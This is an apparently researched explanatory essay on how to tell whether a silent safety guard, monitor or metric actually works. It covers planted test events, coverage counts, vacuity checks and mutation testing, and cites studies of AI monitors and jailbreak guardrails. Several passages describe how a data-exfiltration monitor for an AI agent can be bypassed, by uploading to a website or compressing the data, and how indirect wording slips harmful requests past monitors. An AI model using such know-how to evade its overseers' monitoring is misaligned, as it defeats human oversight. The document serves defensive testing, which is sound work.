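| Arm | What a quiet result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | The model says yes to this prompt out of habit | Any disturbance might produce a yes |
| Injection with obvious questions | The injection makes the model say yes to everything | It may change answers the model is less sure of |
| Injection with ambiguous or confusing questions | The injection unsettles uncertain answers in general | The experiment's framing may encourage a yes |
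| Injection with the same framing and another question | The framing and the disturbance together produce a yes | The other question may be less believable, or its prompt longer |
| Random pattern of the same size | Any change of that size produces a yes | Concept patterns may disturb the model more |
| Injection with a request for the first word | Ordinary steering explains the correct names | The model may have a habitual first word |
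| Answers scored against unrelated concepts | Lucky guesses explain the correct names | Steering may explain them |
| All of these together | The simplest explanations based on habit, wording or steering | Whether the model can report states that nobody injected, and whether the other details in its reports are true |

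## Why a guard or metric that never fires is hard to interpret

Gemma never reported 63 of the injected concepts, and the zeros alone couldn't show why. Engineers have the same problem with guards, which are checks meant to react to a specified event, such as monitors, filters, or gates that block a software release. If a guard has raised no alarm for a month, the event may not have happened, or the guard may be incapable of firing.

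### Where an alarm can get lost

Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm whenever an AI agent emails customer data outside the company. Here are the reasons it might stay silent, in the order in which an event would meet them:

| Reason | Example | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No event occurred | The agent sent only harmless emails | A logged check for every email, all with low scores |
| The event bypassed the guard | The agent uploaded the data to a website | Nothing in the monitor's log, though the network log may show the upload |
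| The guard didn't run | The monitor crashed on Monday | Fewer logged checks than emails |
| The guard couldn't recognize the event | The data were in a compressed file | A logged check that looks like one for a harmless email |
| The threshold was out of reach | The alarm needs a score of 0.95, and no email can score above 0.9 | Scores that bunch below the threshold, if the log includes scores |
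| Nobody recorded the alarm | The alert went to a closed mailbox | An alarm in the monitor's own log that is missing from the report |

Comparing the number of logged checks with the number of emails would reveal the crash but not the upload. Detecting the upload requires a record that the monitor didn't produce. The compressed file is the hardest to find, because its log entry is the same as a harmless email's.

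*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026), an account of failed checks in a software project, gives real examples of several of these. Jeon wrote a check to keep words that could identify the project out of a code repository. The check examined only new changes, so it passed them even though an older version in the repository's history still contained a list of those words. He later discovered that, because of a missing setting, the version-control software had never run the check automatically in his copy. He had assumed the check was working because its file was there.

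He also describes a four-stage filter whose last three stages had recorded no rejections. The stages run in order, so rows rejected by the first stage never reached the others, but he first concluded that only one stage ever rejects anything. Anyone who runs two safety filters in sequence will have this problem, because a better first filter makes the second one's count less informative.

A guard can also run on every case and fail to recognize what it is looking for. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects language-model judges, counted how often a judge declined to answer. Providers mark refusals with different codes, so a program that recognized only one provider's code would have reported zero refusals for all the others. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) tested guards meant to keep a company's AI agents to their assigned jobs. A guard with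 only a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks but just 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a hotel.

### How likely a silent guard is to be inert

How much silence should worry an engineer depends on how many events the guard had a chance to catch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a guard is inert, and that a working one catches 90% of events. If events occur independently and the expected number in a given period is λ, a working guard stays silent with probability e^(−0.9λ). An inert guard always stays silent, so by Bayes's theorem

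P(inert | silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.9λ))

| Expected events in the period | Chance that a working guard is silent | Chance that a silent guard is inert | Expected number of missed events, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 11% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 62% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 91% | 4.6 |

A guard that never fires shows the same zero on a dashboard whether the expected number of events it should catch was 0.1 or three. With 0.1 expected events, the zero is almost no evidence about whether the guard works. With three, the guard is probably inert, and the best estimate is that it missed two events.

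The expected number of events must come from a source other than the guard, such as customer complaints or a manual audit. Without such a source, silence tends to reassure people. Suppose an engineer thinks that expected counts of 0.1 and 3 events are equally likely. After a silent period, the chance that events are common falls from 50% to 15%, and the chance that the guard is inert rises only to 18%. Both updates are correct, but if events are in fact common, the chance that the guard is inert is 62%, so the guard is least likely to be working when the company needs it.

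False alarms can help show whether a silent guard is working, even when real events are unlikely. A working guard with a 5% false-positive rate has only a 0.6% chance of staying silent on 100 independent harmless inputs. If we initially put the probability that the guard is inert at 10%, silence on all 100 raises it to about 95%.

The calculation allows for only two states, working and inert, but a real guard may stop detecting one kind of event while still detecting others.

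### A gate that passed without running its checks

Jeon's main case is a release gate that was silent for about two weeks because some of its checks had not run. The gate tested software that stored time-stamped sensor readings and applied detection rules to them. Before each release, it ran the rules on stored data and compared the results with the expected ones. Its checks included a null arm, which tested whether a detector stayed silent when it should.

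On the recorded run, one of the databases had not been set up. Every check that needed it produced an error, and the gate marked those checks as unavailable. Neither of the two false-positive checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds. It finished quickly because much of the work was never done, but people are unlikely to investigate a build for being fast.

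The gate was faulty because it counted failures only among the checks that had returned a result, and passed if it found no failures. A null arm that never ran had none, so it got a perfect score. Another rule combined the results of the checks that had run into a single true-or-false value and failed the release only if that value was false. If no check had run, the value was a "no answer" marker, which isn't false, so the gate also passed.

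Each earlier step was reasonable on its own. The data loader caught the database error, printed a warning and continued, and marking a check as unavailable accurately records that it didn't run. But nothing compared the number of checks that had run with the number that should have.

The repair added that comparison, which is a coverage count, and a third possible verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does:

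| Checks run | Violations found | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 6 of 8 | 0 | Pass | Unable to determine |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | Fail | Fail |

The next build failed because only six of the eight checks ran, the same result that had passed for two weeks. Builds passed again only after the developers fixed the gaps and all eight checks ran. Jeon also wrote eleven tests for the new decision rule, six of which failed on the old code. He recommends always testing a gate with an input on which no check runs, because inputs that produce results will never reveal this fault.

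A coverage count is reliable only if its expected number is correct. The repaired gate derives that number from the definitions of the checks, so adding a check raises it automatically. A number typed into the code would soon be out of date. The expected number also has to be calculated independently of whatever removed the missing cases. Jeon's own word checker dropped deleted files before counting, so when four files had changed, it reported that it had scanned three of three.

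After the repair, the gate confirmed that each check had run, but it still didn't block the release when a detection rule ran and missed the condition it was meant to detect. It only printed the result on the console. Separate work later found a detector that was firing by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the console would have shown six detections out of seven instead of seven, and the build would still have passed. Blocking releases on missed detections is harder than counting checks, because some detection rules are supposed to find nothing, and the gate would have to distinguish these from rules that failed.

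This single-author report covers one anonymized system, which contained no AI model and which readers can't inspect. Jeon acknowledges that he examined only the two gate rules that decided the recorded run. He describes eight further cases in which someone mistook a description of a system for its actual state, but he went looking for them, so they can't show how common the problem is. The counting fault doesn't depend on these limits, because any program that passes when it has counted zero failures will also pass when it has nothing to count.

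### Missing results that count as good ones

AI evaluations have the same fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a judge's prompt and kept the version whose scores were closest to human scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently substituted a score of 3 on every scale. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

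A constant-answer control would have helped before anything broke. A judge that always gives a 3 has an error of 0.92, and the original judge's error was already higher, at 0.96.

The same system also had the opposite failure. After another rewrite, an agent returned correct answers in a list instead of the expected format, and the scoring program crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the evaluation either stopped, which at least leads someone to investigate, or recorded a pass rate of 0%.

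In safety tests, missing output tends to look like good behaviour because the score is usually a count of bad replies. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, discloses that it counts three empty responses as safe refusals. Three responses are unlikely to matter much. But suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of 1,000 questions, and a server fault blanks 200 of its replies at random. About 40 unsafe answers remain, and counting the blanks as safe lowers the unsafe rate to 4%. If every reply is blank, the model gets a perfect safety score.

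In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) documented twelve defects in the instruments of a safety evaluation, six of which made models look safer than they were. They argue that a broken safety evaluation fails in this direction by default.

Giving missing results their own category fixes this but makes judges harder to compare. A judge that declines the hard cases may do better on the rest, and two judges that decline different cases are scored on different sets. *JudgeSense* reports refusals separately and compares judges on the items that all of them answered. It also reports a harsher score that counts every refusal as a disagreement. If the same judge ranks first in both comparisons, the refusals didn't decide which judge came first.

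### Rules that hold because nothing tested them

Logicians call a rule vacuously true if it holds only because the situation it covers never arose. The rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in any system where nobody makes a request. This matters in formal verification, where engineers use software to prove that a design obeys its rules in every possible run. They write the rule as

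AG(req → AF grant)

AG means "at every point in every run", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens next". The arrow means "if, then", and an if-then statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Therefore, a design in which a faulty wire blocks all requests passes with a correct proof.

The rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant" passes if there are no requests. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* uses this example to explain a method for detecting such passes, which Ilan Beer and colleagues published in 1997. The method changes part of the rule and checks it again. If the rule still holds when "a grant" is replaced with something impossible, there were no requests. The method can also produce what Beer and colleagues call an interesting witness, a run that obeys the rule and does contain a request.

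An evaluator can check a log the same way. To check the claim that a monitor blocked every attempt to email customer data, the evaluator also tests the opposite claim, that the monitor allowed every attempt. If both are true, there were no attempts. This is easy to miss in code because Python's `all()` function returns `True` for an empty list. The equivalent of an interesting witness is one logged attempt that the monitor blocked.

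Checking whether the opposite claim also holds would have caught only half of the problem with Jeon's gate. No false-positive checks ran, so "all of them passed" and "all of them failed" are both true, which shows that the pass is vacuous. Six of the eight consistency checks ran and passed, so "all of them failed" is false and the result looks sound, even though two checks are missing. As Jeon points out, the classic work on vacuity in testing assumes that every case produces a result. Detecting cases that drop out before they are tallied is a separate problem, which requires a coverage count that compares the number of results with the number of cases expected.

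### Whether enough activity passed through the tested part

A check can run as planned and still have no real chance of detecting anything. Zhu and Chang built their protocol, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, around this problem. In their simulated system, the evaluator looks for faults in 24 components of a policy, a program that chooses actions in response to demand. If the policy never uses a component, a fault there changes nothing in the records, so a report of "no fault detected" would be true but wouldn't show whether the component is faulty.

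The protocol therefore required enough data before it scored a component. Each component had 15 recorded batches of data at each of three levels of demand. It qualified at a level only if the policy had used it enough in at least 14 of the 15 fault-free reference batches. Otherwise the protocol abstained. A second test applied the same requirement to matched pairs of reference and current batches, because two sets with 14 usable batches each may have only 13 usable pairs.

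Of the 72 combinations of component and demand level, 55 passed the first test and 54 of those passed the second. Only those 54 could be labeled "not detected", and the other 18 stayed in the results as abstentions. A detector that found every fault in the 54 eligible combinations would have a detection rate of 100% among them, but only 75% across all 72 planned combinations. Zhu and Chang recommend publishing both denominators.

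They then planted faults in parts of a component that carried different shares of its traffic, meaning the policy's normal activity in that component. They chose these parts either at random or with a preference for busy ones.

| Share of traffic affected | Faults detected, random selection | Faults detected, busy parts preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| 30% | 17 of 54 | 13 of 54 |
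| 50% | 37 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
| 75% | 52 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| 95% | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |

At the same threshold, the detector caught everything at the bottom of the table and nothing at the top. If it never fires, that is good evidence against a fault that affects nearly all of a component's traffic, but no evidence against one that affects 15%.

The share of parts altered predicted outcomes less well than the amount of traffic affected. A fault in half of a component's parts may affect almost no traffic if the policy rarely uses them, and a fault in one busy part may affect most of it. A statistical model that used traffic gave the actual outcomes about 13% more probability, on average, than one that used the share of parts altered (interval 6% to 21%). For an AI agent, this suggests counting how often the agent reached the situation a guard covers rather than how many lines of policy the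 guard enforces. However, the experiment used only one simulator, and its thresholds were chosen for that simulator.

The protocol also deals with alarms that only look false. A separate detector watched for changes in the data, and it raised an alarm on 29 of 45 batches in which nobody had planted a fault. That looks like a false-positive rate of 64%. But the detector's reference data came from the middle level of demand:

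| Demand level | Alarms on fault-free batches |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 of 15 |
| 7 (same as the reference) | 0 of 15 |
| 9 | 14 of 15 |

The detector was meant to detect conditions that no longer matched its reference, which was the case at demand levels 5 and 9. A batch without a fault is a null arm for a fault detector, but it is a null arm for a detector of changed conditions only if the conditions are also unchanged. Zhu and Chang treat an alarm caused by changed conditions as a reason to recompute the reference, not as a sign of a fault. They tested recomputing only with the original data, which could not change the result, so the experiment doesn't show that recomputing would help.

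### Metrics that hardly vary

A metric that gives every system the same score is ambiguous in the same way as a guard that never fires. The systems may be equal, or the metric may be insensitive to their differences. A script that pressed random keys got 1.0 on *CogArena*'s score for reaching the end of an experiment, so that score is nearly insensitive to differences between systems.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a practical rule for interpreting a score of zero. If a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. For example, the instructions may leave out a file name that the grader requires. The remedy is to grade a solution that is known to work, much like the automatic solver in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. If the grader rejects that solution too, the zero is not evidence of what the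 model can do.

A score that stays near 100% may be intended. Anthropic recommends such scores for regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do. But a regression test is useful only if its score would fall when something broke, and a long run of perfect scores doesn't show that it would.

Zhang and colleagues found a metric that barely varied between models that behaved very differently. They gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar themes, all disguised with look-alike characters from other alphabets. Evaluations of such attacks usually report only how often the model refuses, but the researchers also calculated the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

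| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain text | Harmful requests refused, disguised | Harmless requests refused, disguised | Gap when disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 93% | 48% | 45 points |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 91% | 63% | 28 points |

The third column shows the usual metric, on which the models are within eight points of each other and Llama ranks first. Four identical models would typically differ by about four points by chance. On the harmless requests, the models differ by 69 points, and Llama refused nearly every disguised request, harmful or harmless. Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text, so its 91% is weak evidence that it recognizes harm well.

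The usual metric also did not show an improvement. Over one model's successive stages of safety and skills training, its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance, while the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 points to 46.

The attack also came with a template that told the model the text was encoded. As a sham control, Zhang and colleagues put undisguised requests into the same template. For two of the four models, the template rather than the characters caused the loss of discrimination. A second disguise gave different results, with Llama's gap at 18 points. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that refusing disguised text is wrong, and the models they tested are far smaller than the leading ones.

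### Why a block rate is not an error rate

A guard that fires now and then seems easier to judge, but the share of requests it blocks doesn't reveal either of its error rates. As with the web pages flagged as AI-written, the rate also depends on how common the target is. Each of these guards blocks 200 of 10,000 requests, or 2%:

| Harmful requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
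|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | Unknown | 2% |

The first guard is perfect, the second misses nine in ten harmful requests, and the third blocks only harmless ones. A block rate of zero is slightly more informative, because it means the guard made no false blocks on this traffic. It still gives no information about sensitivity unless we know that the traffic included harmful requests.

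Pal and colleagues, whose guard runs in production at Uber, track the rates at which it allows and blocks requests, but they use changes in these rates only to decide what to investigate. Their system also rejects 2.1% of production traffic for exceeding a length limit, before the guard's model reads it. A dashboard that counted those rejections as blocks would show a plausible block rate of 2.1% even if the model approved everything it read.

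Estimating a guard's error rates requires labeled requests. For unlabeled production traffic, Pal and colleagues have a stronger model classify each sampled interaction without knowing the guard's decision. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the two disagree and check a sample of those where they agree, because two language models can make the same mistake and reviewing only disagreements would miss it. Using this method, they report that the guard wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%.

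Reviewing real traffic is slow when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard catches 90% of harmful requests, a reviewer who picks allowed requests at random would have to read about 10,000, on average, to find one that the guard missed. It is usually quicker to plant harmful requests and count how many the guard blocks.

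## Testing whether a silent guard works

A planted positive is a known event that someone inserts to see whether a guard reacts. Suppose a guard has a 10% chance of being inert and otherwise catches 90% of events. If it catches one planted event, it isn't inert. If it misses, the chance that it is inert rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, and missing a second, unrelated event raises it to 92%. Without planted events, the chance would reach 53% only after a silent period with about 2.6 expected events, and no amount of silence could show that the guard works.

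Here are five ways to test a guard, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Procedure | Causes of silence it can expose | Causes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give the guard a known event directly | The guard can't recognize the event, or its threshold is out of reach | Events that bypass the guard, a guard that isn't running in the live system, lost alarms |
| Plant an event at the start of the real path | A bypass, a guard that isn't running or a lost alarm on that route | Faults on other routes or with other kinds of event |
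| Vary the strength of the event | Real events are too weak for the guard | Kinds of event that nobody planted |
| Break the guard and run its tests | Some part of the guard has never been shown to work | Checks that nobody wrote |
| Run the system with and without the guard | Alarms go off but don't change what happens | Which part of the guard failed |

### Giving the guard a known event

The quickest test is to give the guard an input it should catch, which takes minutes and is much more informative than inspecting the guard's settings. Jeon describes database backups that existed, had plausible sizes and matched their recorded checksums. None of them would load, and the first attempt to restore one exposed the faults within seconds.

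A guard that catches one planted event is not completely inert, but measuring its sensitivity takes more events. If it catches 20 of 20 independent planted events, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 86%. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-flag rate when the guard flags none of 20 clean documents. If it catches 19 of 20 planted events, the lower bound on its sensitivity is 78%.

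These bounds apply only to events like the planted ones. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Measuring the Checker* how much the choice of events matters. They tested the official checker in KernelBench, the benchmark on which programs that return a constant could pass some tests. They made small faulty changes to correct programs and counted how many it missed.

| Kind of fault | Number planted | Missed |
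|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a minus in place of a plus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as swapped rows and columns | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as a changed rule for breaking ties | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as dropping the last items of a list | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization, where parallel steps don't wait for each other | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as rounding too coarsely | 271 | 78.6% |

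The checker missed 16.9% of faults overall, but nearly half of the faults were arithmetic, which are easy to generate and catch. If the six kinds of fault had equal weight, the miss rate would be 28%. Someone who planted only arithmetic faults would conclude that the checker catches 91% of faults, even though it misses almost four in five precision faults.

Du and colleagues counted a fault only if they found a valid input on which the altered program verifiably failed. They set aside 869 altered programs without such an input, because some changes make no difference to the output and a checker is right to ignore them. Anyone who tests a guard by planting events should likewise check that each event warrants a response.

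### Planting an event at the start of the real path

A guard that catches an event in a direct test may never receive one in the live system. To test the whole path without risking a leak of real data, the engineer has an agent email invented customer data, using the same tools and account type as the real agents. The engineer then checks for the alarm where the person on duty would see it. If the alarm isn't there, the engineer can compare the logs to find where it disappeared.

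*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, traced planted errors through whole workflows by changing one value at a time and recording which later check, if any, failed first.

| What caught the altered value | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check on a later step | 4,711 | 26% |
| The final check | 823 | 5% |
| Only a difference from the known correct outcome | 6,394 | 36% |
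| Nothing | 5,929 | 33% |

The checks themselves caught fewer than a third of the changes. The rest, some of which may have been harmless, would have gone unnoticed without a known correct outcome to compare with. The builders had also found that 76 of the 135 final checks they had accepted used only values computed during the run. Such a check can pass a run whose results agree with each other but are all wrong, so the builders tied the checks to the correct values before using them.

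Planted errors can also reveal that a whole set of measurements is uninformative. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used synthetic financial audit documents and found that 100 planted errors were statistically indistinguishable from clean baselines. As the paper points out, nobody could have discovered this without knowing where the errors were.

### Finding the weakest event the guard catches

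Chemists call the smallest amount of a substance that an instrument can reliably detect its limit of detection. An engineer can find a guard's limit by planting weaker and weaker versions of the same event. Suppose a monitor for leaked customer data gives these results:

| Customer records in the email | Emails flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 |
| 100 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 | 11 of 20 |
| 1 | 2 of 20 |
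| 0 | 1 of 20 |

The monitor is good at detecting leaks of 100 records or more and catches about half of the leaks of ten. It flags emails containing one record barely more often than clean emails. If an agent is most likely to leak one customer's address at a time, a month without alarms is almost no evidence about whether it has leaked any.

The limit may also depend on something nobody thought to vary, such as the size of the input. KernelBench's official check accepts errors of up to about 0.01. One of its problems applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the correct outputs average 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. A program that returns only zeros is therefore well within the tolerance and passes every time. With 64 numbers, the largest relative error the check can miss is 39%. Running more random trials doesn't help, because every trial uses the same tolerance.

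Making the planted event as strong as possible can also cause the check to reject correct programs. Two correct programs may round numbers differently, and Du and colleagues found that some very large inputs magnify the difference enough to trigger a rejection. Their reconstruction of a published recipe for random testing rejected correct programs 107 times. Those rejections make the check look stricter without making it better at finding faults. Each planted event therefore needs a clean counterpart of the same size and form.

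The engineer should also save the guard's scores. Without them, a detector that crosses its threshold by a tiny margin, like the one in Jeon's project, looks the same as one that crosses it by a wide margin.

### Breaking the guard to test its tests

Most guards are software, and most software has automated tests that should fail when the code breaks. Mutation testing checks those tests by breaking the code on purpose, one small change at a time, and counting how many changes make a test fail.

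In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) examines his own program, which checks packages of evidence behind published claims and refuses faulty ones. He deleted the statements that make the program refuse a package, one at a time, and reran all the tests after each deletion.

| Stage | Deletions that made a test fail |
|---|---|
| Original tests | 37 of 112 (33%) |
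| After fixing four known faults and adding tests for them | 39 of 119 (33%) |
| After adding a test for each remaining refusal | 112 of 119 (94%) |

At the start, he could delete any one of 75 refusals without any test failing. Those refusals may have worked, but no test had shown that they did. The tests included 16 faulty packages he had built to prove that the program could refuse, but on their own these detected only 10 of the 112 deletions. Fixing the known faults hardly changed the overall results, which is a warning to teams that add tests only after incidents.

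Hill measured a single program that he wrote himself. He also acknowledges that the rise to 94% partly follows from the method, since a test written for a particular refusal should fail when that refusal is removed. Mutation testing can't find a check that nobody wrote. One of the four faults was a missing requirement, so there was no statement to delete.

The mutation test can also report success without testing anything. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for chip design, originally counted an altered design as caught if it didn't compile, even though no test had run on it. Of 1,245 altered designs, 96 didn't compile, and simulation caught 1,105 of the other 1,149, or 96.2%. Counting the 96 as caught would raise this only to 96.5%. But on a task where most of the altered designs didn't compile, a useless set of tests could get an excellent score. On seven occasions, Hill's own measuring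 tools reported success while measuring nothing, and one of them returned a perfect score.

A guard that consists of a language model has few lines of code to delete, so an engineer can instead replace the model with a stub, a stand-in program that approves everything. If all the tests still pass, none of them depends on the guard's judgement.

### Running the system with and without the guard

A guard exists to change what happens, and the most direct test of that is to run the same system with and without it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, did this with simulated household robots. They gave a robot controlled by GPT-4o unsafe instructions under five kinds of attack, then recorded how often each guard failed to intervene and how often the episode ended in harm. These are averages for four of the set-ups:

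| Guard | Episodes with no intervention | Episodes ending in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| EMBGuard, reading the instruction and the camera image | 64.1% | 32.4% |
| RoboGuard, reading the plan | 82.1% | 23.9% |

RoboGuard is the worst of the three guards on interventions alone, but on harm it is clearly better than this version of EMBGuard and not far behind Llama Guard. The two rankings can differ because a robot often fails to carry out a dangerous instruction even without a guard, and stopping an attempt that would have failed prevents no harm.

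RoboGuard also reduced harm by more than its interventions can explain. It intervened in about 18% of episodes, yet the harm rate fell by 24 points, so at least six points must have come from something else even if every intervention prevented harm. The discrepancy appears under all five attacks, so it is probably not just luck. Adding the guard may have changed how the robot planned. A sham guard, which goes through the same steps but never intervenes, would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on detection.

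When harm is rare, comparing outcomes can take thousands of runs in each arm. Nobody should switch off a live guard to get those runs, so the comparison should be done in a simulator or test environment.

### Guards that catch what the model already refuses

A guard can work as designed and still add very little if the system would have behaved well without it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured this for seven monitors that screen requests to a language model.

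Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, varying how explicitly they made the request. Language models and human annotators checked that the purpose hadn't changed. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, got eight tries at each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. He set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts.

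Here are the results for the indirect versions and the four monitors that read only text:

| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

Three monitors that read the target model's activations had ratios of 2.8 to 3.2. The problem doesn't show up in AUROC, the usual summary statistic, which is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Qwen3Guard had a respectable AUROC of 0.85 on the indirect requests but caught only 26% of those the model answered.

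Converting WildGuard's rates into approximate counts shows how misleading a large number of flags can be:

| Wording | Requests flagged, of 647 | Requests the model answers | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 640 | 12 | 9 |
| Direct | 570 | 71 | 52 |
| Indirect | 350 | 340 | 160 |

The monitor flags nearly all the blunt requests, but the model would have answered only nine more of them without it. It raises about half as many flags on the indirect requests but prevents far more answers. The three levels of wording also serve as a strength series, with Llama Guard 3's flag rate falling from 94% to 77% to 15% as the wording softens. A test set of blunt requests would therefore reveal very little about the requests that get through.

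Karne's proposal is to report the monitor's recall on the requests that the model would answer, alongside the usual figures:

conditional recall = answered harmful requests flagged / answered harmful requests

For these 647 requests, that means sampling 5,176 replies for each level of wording and having a judge grade them.

Karne checked whether the indirect requests were milder, which could make the model right to answer them. The check covered the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. For 297 of them (86%), two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful, which suggests that milder requests explain few of these cases. However, the definition of an answered request is generous, because a request counts as answered even if the model refuses it seven times out of eight.

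Karne also says that catching a request the model would refuse adds nothing. That is true only while the model keeps refusing. If the developer updates the model, or an attacker finds a way around its refusals, those catches may start to matter. Conditional recall applies to one monitor paired with one model, so it needs to be measured again when either changes. Ordinary recall is still worth reporting as a rough guide to how the monitor would perform with a model that refuses less often.

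Adding a second monitor helped little because the monitors tended to miss the same requests. Each pair blocked a request if either monitor flagged it. With a shared false-positive limit of 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. Training helped more. After training on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9% of a set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%.

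### How often to repeat the test

A guard that works now may later break without anyone noticing. Safety engineers have the same problem with shutdown valves, which may sit unused for years, so they calculate how likely a valve is to fail when it is needed.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and someone tests the guard every T years and immediately repairs any failure. The chance that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this over the interval between tests:

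average chance of being dead = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ λT/2

The division by two is there because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests. The same formula appears in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, a document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which takes it from the standard BS EN 61508-6. For a guard with 0.1 hidden failures a year:

| Test interval | Average chance that the guard is dead | Missed events a year, if one occurs each month |
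|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 0.6 |
| One month | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| One week | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The exact value for yearly tests is 4.8%. The last column includes only events missed because the guard was not working, and its values hold only if nobody notices the failure when an event gets through.

A test that covers only part of the guard has limited value, however often someone runs it. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 failures a year and a full test every four years, which makes the average chance of failure 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect failures that occur at a combined rate of 0.009 a year, lowers this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would still leave 1.4%, because only the full test can find the remaining failures. Planting an email with an obvious leak every day is also a partial test. It would quickly show that a monitor had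 crashed, but not that the monitor can't read compressed files.

HSE also advises that the rate of real events multiplied by the test interval should be far below one, so that testers find a failure before a real event exposes it. If real events happen once a month, monthly tests are too infrequent.

The assumption of a constant failure rate suits valves better than software, which tends to break when someone changes it. A team should therefore also rerun the planted events after every change to the guard, the model it monitors, or the path between them.

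### Objections to planted events

Planted events may be easier to catch than real ones. KernelBench's arithmetic faults show that this can happen, and *Blind testing in firearms*, a study of a forensic laboratory, cites the same complaint about the declared tests that examiners take. Easy events are still useful, because a monitor that overlooks a thousand customer records in plain text will also miss them in a compressed file. To include harder events, the tester can vary the events' strength, reuse past incidents and ask outsiders to design new ones.

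AI developers have begun to do this. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of the Anthropic monitor that allows or blocks a coding agent's next action. The testers inserted failures of different severity into records of real coding sessions. They expect to repeat such tests periodically and when new versions of a monitor come out. A staff member at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, found several new vulnerabilities and produced examples of covert attacks (METR 2026). METR later announced a similar exercise at OpenAI.

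Results on planted events shouldn't stand in for results on real ones. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) created artificial violations because it had too few natural ones to develop its scanners, but it left the artificial ones out of its performance figures. Leaving them out isn't possible when no real cases exist. According to the news site AINews, OpenAI found no scheming or sabotage in real use of its internal coding agents, although both appeared in synthetic tests. How reassuring the finding from real use is depends on what share of the synthetic cases the monitor caught.

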